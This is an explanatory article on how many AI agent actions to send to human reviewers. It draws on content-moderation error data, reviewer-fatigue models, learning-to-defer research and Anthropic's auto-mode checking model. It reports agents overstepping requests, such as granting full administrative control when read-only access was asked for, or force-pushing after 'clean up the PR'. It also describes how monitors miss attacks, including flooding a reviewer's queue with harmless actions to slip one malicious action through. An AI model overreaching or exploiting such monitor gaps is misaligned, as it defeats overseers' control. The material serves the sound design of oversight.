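In January 2025 Meta began to focus its automatic enforcement on illegal and severe violations because of the number of wrongful removals. For less severe violations, it would rely more on users to report a post first. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

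Its later reports give figures for wrongful removals and for harmful content left up. The table's last column shows the share of all Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Violent content, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06% to 0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | Rose |
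| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19% to 0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief doubling caused by a bug | 0.15% to 0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20% to 0.21% |

Wrongful removals clearly fell, but partly because Meta removed less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in early 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If a company halves its removals and the share that are wrong falls from 15% to 9%, its wrongful removals fall by 70%. They would fall by 50% even if the share stayed at 15%.

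More violent content also stayed up. The clearest evidence is Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributes the rise on Facebook to changes the company made to reduce mistakes. Meta had little reason to admit this unless it was true.

The full rise, to about three times the level of late 2024, is harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples it measures. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help with the measurement from the next reports onwards. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Most other categories stayed roughly level, and nudity on Facebook fell in 2026 after Meta used language models to find more of it.

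A platform can also reduce its recorded violations by narrowing its rules. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the January changes affected how Meta assesses hate speech, so stable figures probably don't reflect what people see. Outside checks suggest that more harmful content is staying up. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions don't bind the platforms, reviewed over 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech. It disagreed with 61% of Facebook's refusals and 74% of Instagram's, Courthouse News reports. Those were disputed cases, so they are weak evidence of the error rate for ordinary posts.

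Signal detection theory predicts much of this, since a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems. It also gave some of them more information, which can improve their judgments regardless of the threshold.

Meta has since handed more decisions to language models, which by June 2026 had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. A new threshold alone couldn't improve both, so if the figures are right, the models have better judgment. But the figures are averages, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees have complained that the systems handle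 nuance badly, particularly outside English.

### The human cost of a concentrated queue

Meta also uses language models to remove posts that are very probably harmless from the review queue, so violations and difficult cases make up more of what moderators see. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) shows how much the share of violations can rise. On a large video platform, violations were very rare in ordinary traffic but made up 13% to 20% of the videos that software had marked with hints for reviewers.

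Whether a moderator sees more disturbing material in total depends on what the employer does with the time saved. In the running example, good ranking cuts the day's queue from 1,000 items to 100 and the harmful ones from 10 to 8. The proportion of harmful items is eight times as high, but the moderator sees slightly fewer of them. If the employer fills the day with 1,000 items at the new proportion, the moderator sees 80 harmful ones. Social media platforms have almost endless material to fill the time.

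Gray's experience shows how a concentrated queue can harm a moderator. The pornography hadn't bothered him much, but after a transfer to a "high priority" queue he watched executions and a stoning, and couldn't stop thinking about them. He and Burke both say doctors diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. These cases show that the work can do serious harm, but not how often it does.

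Evidence that distress makes moderators less accurate is weaker. Some moderators at a site in Austin told Bloomberg News that many colleagues played music or films to pay as little attention as possible. Barrett links this to difficult working conditions in general, so disturbing posts may be only part of the cause. Gray and Burke both had symptoms and falling scores, but two cases aren't enough to show that the symptoms lowered the scores.

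YouTube said in 2020 that it limited moderators to five hours of content review a day, according to Digital Trends. At a constant pace, cutting review time from eight hours to five reduces the number of disturbing posts each moderator sees by three-eighths, which is small compared with an eightfold rise in the density of such posts. Capping the number of severe items each person reviews would address the problem more directly. Facebook has offered tools that blur images, remove colour or mute sound, which make posts less vivid but could also hide details needed to judge them. There is little evidence on how well limits on exposure or these tools protect moderators' health or accuracy.

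### What applies to AI agents

To check 1,000 AI actions a day, the reviewer in the running example would have to keep up the pace that Gray kept only when his queue was backed up. Reviews of AI actions also need two error figures, so a company that boasts of fewer needless interruptions should also publish its estimate of how many harmful actions went ahead.

People who review AI actions would mostly be spared the trauma that content moderators face, since a command that deletes a database isn't distressing to read. Reviewing only difficult commands could still be tiring, and if the employer refilled the queue as fast as the reviewer emptied it, the reviewer would lose the extra time per decision that sending fewer commands to review was supposed to provide.

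Outsiders can notice content moderators' mistakes more easily than mistakes made by people reviewing an AI agent's actions. A user whose post disappears can appeal, and people who see a harmful post can report it. Often nobody outside the company sees an agent's action, so the company has to look for the errors its reviewers missed.

The largest difference is that platforms can reverse many of their mistakes. TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. But reversing a mistake doesn't always repair the damage. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action, Wallace reports. Removing a harmful post late also doesn't undo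 its effect on people who have already seen it.

A platform can often let software act first and have people correct its mistakes afterwards, but a company whose agent can delete the only copy of a database needs a person to check the action beforehand.

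## Deciding how many actions to send to a person

Checking an action before it runs takes some of a reviewer's attention and keeps an agent waiting, so a company has to decide how many checks to ask for. The share of harmful actions that reviewers stop is the share they see multiplied by the share of those they catch, and both factors change with the number of reviews.

### Finding the break-even point

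Suppose agents take *N* actions a day and the company sends a fraction *e* of them to a reviewer. Let *s*(*e*) be the share of all harmful actions that this selection includes. It rises from 0 when nobody reviews anything to 1 when a person reviews everything. The reviewer has *n* = *eN* actions to judge and catches a share *r*(*n*) of the harmful ones among them, which may fall as *n* grows. Under total review people stop a share *r*(*N*) of the harmful actions, so selective review stops more when:

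***s*(*e*) × *r*(*eN*) > *r*(*N*)**

If the company sends slightly more actions to the reviewer, the reviewer sees more of the harmful ones (*s* rises) but catches a smaller share of those they see (*r* falls). The change is worthwhile as long as *s* grows by a larger percentage than *r* shrinks.

The table applies this to the running example of 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The catch rates are invented. Each of the last three columns shows how many harmful actions the reviewer stops, out of those they are shown.

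| Actions reviewed | Catch rate | Good risk ranking | Poor risk ranking | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 4.3 of 7 | 1.6 of 2.5 | 0.3 of 0.5 |
| 100 | 60% | 4.8 of 8 | 2.4 of 4 | 0.6 of 1 |
| 200 | 55% | 5.0 of 9 | 3.0 of 5.5 | 1.1 of 2 |
| 400 | 45% | 4.3 of 9.5 | 3.4 of 7.5 | 1.8 of 4 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3.0 of 10 | 3.0 of 10 | 3.0 of 10 |

The reviewer is the same in every column, but the best number of reviews is about 200 with the good ranking, about 400 with the poor one, and all 1,000 with random choice. With the good ranking, going from 200 to 400 reviews shows the reviewer 6% more harmful actions but cuts the catch rate by 18%, so the reviewer catches fewer of them. With the poor ranking, the same step shows 36% more harmful actions, so the reviewer catches more despite the lower catch rate. Going from 400 to 1,000 with the poor ranking shows a third more harmful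 actions but cuts the catch rate by a third, so the reviewer catches only 89% as many (4/3 × 2/3).

A company with a weak ranking therefore needs more human review than one with a strong ranking, even though its reviewers will catch a smaller share of what they see. The best number of actions to review also depends on how steeply the catch rate falls as the load grows, but not on the reviewers' general level of skill. If every catch rate in the table were half as high, reviewers would stop half as much harm, but the best row in each column would be the same.

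### What the measured catch rates imply

In the study with 1,053 testers, the catch rate was 17% when reviewers were fresh, 5% late on, and 13.6% on average. If reviewing only selected actions keeps reviewers at the fresh rate, the selection has to include over 80% of harmful actions to stop more of them than a total review at the average rate, or over 29% to stop more than one at the late rate. In the running example, the good ranking puts 8 of the 10 harmful actions among the 100 selected, so it would only tie with a total review at the average rate. The poor ranking includes 4 of the 10 and would stop half as many harmful actions as that total review.

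Neither comparison quite fits someone who reviews 1,000 actions a day. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Total review would then catch 5.6% of harmful actions over the day. A reviewer who sees 100 selected actions would average 11%, so the selection would have to include just over half of the harmful actions to match total review. Only the good ranking includes that many. With 50 selected actions, the catch rate would stay at 17%, and the selection would need to include only a third of the harmful actions.

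The sudden drop at 50 prompts is a simplification. The calculation also leaves out any gain from having a higher share of harmful actions in the queue, which tends to make people more willing to say "stop". That gain could be large. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports that players of a browser game missed only one in three threats when about 34% of commands were threats, although they knew the game was about spotting threats.

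People can also make more mistakes on a kind of item when it is more common, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. When 10% of the pictures showed smooth galaxies, people classified 79% of the smooth ones correctly. This fell to 72% when half were smooth and to 62% when 90% were. They received no feedback. After a long run of identical answers, people with uneven sets were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, perhaps because they had expected a more even mix. A reviewer who has approved 60 agent actions in a row might likewise refuse a harmless one because a refusal seems overdue. Telling reviewers roughly how many harmful actions to expect might prevent this.

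### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The simulation in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how fatigue can create a best escalation rate below 100%. Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system allowed actions below a chosen score and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching the next dangerous action after *ℓ* reviews was:

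**chance of a catch = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))**

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity, *C*. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan varied the score needed for escalation and counted how many dangerous actions got through, either because the system allowed them or because the reviewer missed them. Dangerous actions are those that need approval or should be blocked.

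| Capacity (reviews) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action did worse in all three cases. With a capacity of 25, it stopped 43% of dangerous actions, compared with 58% at the best rate. But the best rule sent 80 to 90 of the 125 actions to a person, even though the simulated reviewer tired very quickly.

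A real company shouldn't rely on the figures of 64% and 72%. Because 66% of Turan's actions counted as dangerous, even a flawless ranking would have had to escalate that share to catch them all. On a normal working day almost all actions are harmless, so the best escalation rate could be far lower. The ranking was also weak on these hard cases, and it had to escalate nearly all of the safe actions to make sure every dangerous one was reviewed.

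No people took part, and Turan calls the result a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue curve, whose shape nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model also starts with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 83% of dangerous commands when fresh. Lowering the whole curve by the same proportion wouldn't change which rate is best, as explained above for reviewer skill, but a gentler slope would.

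The order of the queue also affects how many dangerous actions the reviewer stops. In Turan's formula, an action at the end of the queue has no effect on those before it, and the reviewer still has at least a 20% chance of catching it. If the reviewer saw all 125 actions with the riskiest first, total review would stop at least as many dangerous actions as reviewing only the top of the list. Total review does worse in the simulation because the reviewer spends attention on harmless actions before reaching some of the dangerous ones. A company can sort requests from many agents that are waiting in a shared queue, but it often can't sort a single agent's requests, because the agent's next step depends on the answer to the last one.

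Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. With around 250, the attack had about an 80% chance of success at either escalation rate. Escalating fewer actions makes such an attack take more work but doesn't prevent it.

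### When reviewing everything is still best

Selecting actions for review loses its advantage if a company has enough reviewers. In the table for the running example, twenty people with 50 actions each would review everything and stop 6.2 of the 10 harmful actions. If the same twenty saw only the top 400 actions in the good ranking, they would have 20 each and would need a catch rate above 65% to do as well. The lighter workload might not raise their catch rate that far. Twenty reviewers are expensive, but a company that runs a few agents on dangerous equipment may need only two.

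Sending a person only selected actions also has no advantage in this calculation if the catch rate stays level as the load grows. The galaxy experiment found no change in accuracy over its 150 pictures. The researchers had chosen that number to avoid tiring people, so the result doesn't show that fatigue is rare, but it is a reason for a company to measure any decline before planning around it.

Sending only some actions to a person doesn't help if they are chosen no better than chance, unless a heavier load makes reviewers so much worse that they stop fewer harmful actions in total. With random selection, doubling the load would have to cut the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, among those they review, by more than half. Ordinary tiredness may not do this, but a developer who gets so annoyed that they turn prompts off will catch none.

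### Learning to defer

Dividing decisions between software and a person is an established problem in machine learning, called "learning to defer". A typical system has a classifier, which produces an answer, and a second part, which decides whether to hand the case to a person instead. Developers train both on past cases that include the correct answer and the person's answer. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it. For example, if the classifier is 90% sure that a command is harmless, the system should keep the decision if the reviewer is right about such commands 80% of the time, but hand it over if the reviewer is right 95% of the time.

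Most such systems assume that the person's accuracy never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, FALCON, counts the cases the person has already handled and models their accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, then falling along an S-shaped curve. In the main test with everyday photographs, simulated people started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100%, and could fall to between 40% and 50%. FALCON learns by trial and error to use a fixed allowance of human decisions where they help most, which can mean not sending a hard case to a tired person.

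Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, including photographs, colon tissue and mouse bone. They scored each method by its average accuracy across every division of the work, from all-human to all-AI. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The next table shows the scores on the everyday photographs when each method had trained on the fatigue pattern used to test it.

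| Simulated person | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

Taking fatigue into account helped more when the simulated person tired faster. When the person stayed accurate, dividing the work between the person and the AI gave no better results than leaving it all to one of them. With normal or rapid fatigue, a mixture of human and AI decisions beat either working alone. This agrees with the break-even condition, although in that calculation every harmful action that people don't see goes ahead, whereas FALCON's AI gets some of the unseen cases right.

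All the people in these experiments were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But they applied it to simulated judgments of colon tissue, so the curve supports only the size of the decline, not the rest of the model. The simulated people made errors at random, regardless of how hard an image was, and every case tired them equally.

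*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) came closer to real behaviour with a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and tracks whether their recent answers were right. The test replayed the answers of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher for the three people than with a system that did not account for time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the simulated version of the test, most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Hiding the person's results from the system lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

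A person's recent results mattered more when that person departed from the usual pattern, but a system that sends agent actions to a reviewer normally gets no feedback on whether an approval was right. Mou and colleagues add that a system that rarely hands over cases can't detect when the person has recovered. Seeded tests could supply the missing information in both situations if a company runs them often enough.

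However, learning to defer doesn't guarantee good selection. Pesenti and colleagues trained three standard methods on chest X-rays, with a rare class that made up about 3% of the training images. When the systems handed 10% of cases to people, these included 38% to 48% of all the rare-class cases, close to the result of the poor ranking in the running example. The systems may have classified some of the remaining rare-class cases correctly, but people had no chance to correct the mistakes.

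A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system was better at flagging its own mistakes.

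### Setting a limit for each reviewer

A company can use the underlying idea without training such a system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for each risk level and time period. They also advise tracking how long actions wait in the queue, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each action, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and the share of deliberately planted errors they catch.

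A company can estimate the limit on reviews per person with seeded tests, since the report doesn't give a number. It would plant known harmful actions before the selection step on days with different loads, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 reviews per person. For each load, it would measure the share of planted actions that reached a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer stopped. Multiplying the two gives the overall share stopped, for which the running example used invented figures. The company should also vary the pace, since 100 reviews in one hour are harder than 100 spread over a day.

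Reid and colleagues suggest another test, in which reviewers with plenty of time judge a set of the company's past actions. The company then compares their verdicts with what people catch at the normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how much harm gets through because of the workload. The test won't reveal dangers that reviewers can't see even with plenty of time.

These tests can't locate the best load precisely. With 120 seeds reaching reviewers at each load, a measured catch rate of 55% could be off by about 9 percentage points either way. That precision is often enough. In the running example with the good ranking, 100 and 200 reviews stop almost the same number of harmful actions, and both clearly beat reviewing every action. When two loads perform about equally, the lighter one is usually better because agents spend less time waiting.

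### The cost of waiting

Waits grow slowly at first and then very fast as a reviewer approaches full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for requests that arrive at random times:

**average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time**

Here *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's working time spent on reviews, and *v* measures how much review times vary (the variance divided by the square of the average). If all reviews take equally long, *v* is 0. The table assumes that *v* is 1 and that a review takes two minutes on average, so a reviewer can do at most about 240 in an eight-hour day.

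| Reviews per day | Share of time taken up | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 1.4 minutes |
| 200 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 216 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 240 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 216 to 228 reviews more than doubles the wait. A few very long reviews also delay everything queued behind them. If *v* were 5 instead of 1, every wait in the table would triple. These waits are long-run averages, so a queue that empties each night may not reach the longest waits.

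If each review takes two minutes, sending a person 200 actions a day instead of 100 would make those actions wait about seven times as long. With the good ranking, it would also stop roughly one more harmful action a week. Whether this is worth the delay depends on what the harmful action would destroy and what the agents are doing. An agent tidying documentation can wait ten minutes, but one repairing a website that customers can't reach may not be able to.

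*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) uses a simpler model for financial firms, in which every case sent to a person waits the same fixed time. Sending fewer cases then reduces how many wait, but not how long each one waits. The assumption of a fixed wait suits a firm that promises an answer within a day however busy it is. In a congested queue, sending fewer cases also shortens the wait for the remaining ones.

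A long queue can also lower the catch rate even if reviewers aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so sensible reviewers who want to limit delays check less as the queue grows. They let more low- and medium-risk items through unexamined and spend less time on the risky ones. Urging reviewers to be careful won't remove this pressure while others are waiting for them.

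### What to do when the limit is exceeded

One company's records show how a queue can weaken review without anyone planning it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked the company's code changes as AI tools increased their volume. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a substantive human review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. At the peak, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours, and in 2026 still more than about 73. Across all changes, with or without such a review, the slowest tenth took more than about 66 hours at the peak. That figure then fell because the company kept pace by letting more changes through without a substantive review. The share that received one had dropped from about 48% to 21%.

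This was also selective review, but the amount of work affected how much went unexamined more than the danger of the actions did. A company can avoid such drift by deciding in advance what to do when the load exceeds the limit. Reid and colleagues give three options: slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers. Adding reviewers keeps both safety and speed, but they have to be available at short notice and know the systems well enough to judge the actions. Slowing the agents down is more realistic for a sudden rise that lasts an hour.

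Pausing agents keeps the reviewer from being overloaded, but the work still has to wait somewhere. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a cap on how much AI-produced work enters human review, points out that the separate route for work above the cap also has limited capacity. If too much work arrives, a second queue forms there. Someone therefore has to watch the paused agents too, or staff with urgent work will look for a way around the pause.

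A limit can also adjust to conditions during the day. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) criticise fixed risk thresholds because they send too much to people when posts surge or reviewers are absent, and too little when reviewers are free. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the expected benefit of a human decision outweighs the delay it would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. They assume that reviewers are always right, so their model includes the harm from delay but not the effect of workload on accuracy.

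For AI agents, such a rule is safe only if the company also decides what happens to the actions that aren't sent to a reviewer. If the system allows them when reviewers are busy, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless requests and then send the harmful one. If it holds or refuses risky actions until a reviewer is free, the same attack can cause delays but can't get the harmful action approved by default.

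## Choosing which actions a person sees

When a reviewer sees only a limited number of actions, agent designers must choose which ones to show. They use five main kinds of selection rule, and many products combine several.

| A person gets involved when | What the rule needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The action could do severe or permanent damage | A list of dangerous effects and a way to recognise them | Harm builds up from small, harmless-looking steps |
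| The automatic check has low confidence | Confidence that matches accuracy | The check makes confident mistakes |
| The action goes beyond the user's request | A clear record of the request | The request is vague, or is itself harmful |
| The agent reaches a new stage, such as carrying out a plan | A plan that mentions the risky steps | Problems arise after approval |
| Someone watching decides to step in | A person who is watching and can stop the agent in time | The damage takes a second |

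### Severity and reversibility

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should decide how far software may act alone: how bad a mistake would be, whether and how quickly someone can undo it, how much time there is to decide, whether something independent of the agent can verify the result, and whether an adversary can influence the action. It ranks reversibility highest, because being able to undo a mistake limits the harm it does. Lack of time can rule out human review. If a decision is due in ten seconds and a competent person needs a minute, the company must either automate the action or keep it away from the agent.

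Designers usually apply such criteria to whole classes of action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, from those with no side effects up to moving money, filing reports with a regulator, changing access rights and creating further agents. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that only reads, even with no approvals, is less risky than one that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can change that. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example, a system for running scientific computations. Its agents read logs freely and work within the user's own project folders, but they must ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

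Irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to review them all. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%, the running example would have 8 a day, which would take 16 minutes to review at two minutes each. But those 8 might include several of the day's 10 harmful actions or none, since even an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file of passwords, can start a leak.

Recognising an action's effect is also harder than listing dangerous effects. Deleting a folder, for example, is easy to undo if version control holds a copy, but otherwise permanent. Yan had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. The model matched people's main label for 90% of the tools but their full set of labels for only 69%. It labelled each tool rather than each use, so a tool that can both read and delete is treated the same whether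 it is reading or deleting.

Someone must then decide what to do about each effect, and people tend to put that decision off. Yan's participants set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. A severity rule can show a person the right action, but the person may still approve it. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked.

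Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Hossain and colleagues point out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, attaching a file to an email is routine unless the agent copied customer records into that file an hour earlier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that a team of agents can together do something that no single member has the power to do. A rule that scores each action separately will miss both cases, so the rule needs some record of earlier actions.

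### Uncertainty

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that browses the web and handles files. A language model decides whether each action is irreversible or potentially harmful. Its instructions require approval before the agent submits a form, sends an email or buys something, but not before an ordinary web search. The model must also ask the user when it is unsure.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, examines how much a system can decide without asking the user. The researchers collected 205 people's decisions about what data an AI assistant could share, and trained a model to predict them. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on its confident predictions. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a user's past choices, and decisions from one to four earlier requests added 10.8 percentage points. If such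 a system acted on its confident predictions and asked about the rest, about 1 in 18 of the decisions the user never saw would be wrong.

Sending more cases to people doesn't remove those errors if the system is confident about the cases it gets wrong. This may explain why the chest X-ray systems described in the previous section referred fewer than half of the rare cases to people.

Agents can also stop to ask a person when they are unsure. Anthropic found in early 2026 that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments. A company shouldn't rely on such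 questions in auto mode, which now nudges the agent to keep working without them, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Departure from the request

Some actions are harmful only because nobody asked for them. In one incident that Anthropic reports, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Granting that role might be appropriate in another task. A rule that compares the action with the request can separate the two cases.

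Such a rule depends on reading the request strictly. Under the instructions for auto mode's checking model, "can we fix this?" counted as a question, not an order, and "clean up my branches" didn't count as permission to delete a batch of them. A strict reading will exclude some steps that users would be happy with, because they rarely spell out every one. The rule also doesn't protect against harmful requests, so it needs a few prohibitions that no request can override.

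### How auto mode worked in early 2026

Claude Code's auto mode combines severity with departure from the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a middle path between approving every file write and shell command and skipping permission checks altogether. In the design that Anthropic described in early 2026, an action went through up to four steps:

1. Actions on a fixed list of safe tools, such as reading and searching files, ran at once. So did actions that matched a narrow rule of the user's own, such as one allowing code formatters. Auto mode suspended broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would have let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
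2. Edits inside the project folder also ran unchecked, since the user could review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere, went to a checking model. Its first stage gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flagged the action, a second stage considered the same information again, reasoned step by step, and made the final decision.
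4. A blocked action went back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looked for a safer way to continue. The system turned to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody was there to ask, it ended the session.

The checking model received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent had read. This meant that neither a persuasive explanation nor an instruction planted in a file could directly influence the verdict. But if an agent tried to cancel "job abc123", the checking model couldn't determine whether the agent had looked up that name or made it up.

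Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but let through more than twice as many of the overreaching actions. Because the 17% is based on only 52 overreaching actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

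If these rates held in the running example, the first stage alone would stop 84 harmless actions a day and miss 0.7 of the 10 harmful ones. Both stages together would stop 4 harmless actions and miss 1.7 harmful ones. The second stage therefore avoids 80 false alarms for each extra harmful action it lets through, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 80 false alarms. In auto mode, a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once. Losing a database is far worse than 80 retries, so a company with valuable systems might prefer to use the first stage alone for some kinds of command.

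Having a person review the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears would add little safety. In the running example, this queue would hold about 81 actions a day, of which 1 is harmful. Harmful actions would make up 1.3% of the queue, nearly as small a share as under total review. A reviewer who caught 17% of them, like Anthropic's fresh testers, would stop one more harmful action about every six days.

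The user who gave the instructions might be better at judging what they agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the model took this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. A user can more easily say whether they meant a force-push than respond to a general request to approve a command.

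Under the limits of three and 20 blocks, a person is most likely to hear about an agent that keeps trying actions the check rejects, or about a check that lacks information about the company's systems. Ordinary false alarms are unlikely to reach the limit of 20, because at a rate of 0.4% an agent would need about 5,000 actions to collect that many, far more than an average session contains. A single harmful action that the check allows never reaches a person.

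### What changed by August and afterwards

By August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most subscriptions, Anthropic had added some blocks that a user's request can't lift while auto mode is on, mainly against sending code or secrets to outsiders. It had also added information to the checking model's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the input now included whether there was any. Before the agent uploaded code, it included whether the destination was public, private or trusted.

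Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check before and after these improvements by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The 7% doesn't replace the 17% from early 2026, which was measured on 52 actions by agents that were trying to help and went too far, because Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the check. Anthropic's August article gives no new result for those 52 actions.

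Another test provides little evidence that auto mode prevents hijacking. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but even without any checks, the success rate was only 0.09%.

Later updates loosened parts of the design. Early in the year, auto mode blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but according to the documentation as of November, it now allows this by default. An unattended run also no longer ends after repeated blocks. The agent continues without running the blocked actions. A company that measured auto mode in spring would have to measure it again to know which actions its reviewers no longer see.

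### Approving a plan

Users make most of their decisions before the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Approving a plan can replace approving each action separately, and people seem to take that decision seriously, since they reject 39% of plans.

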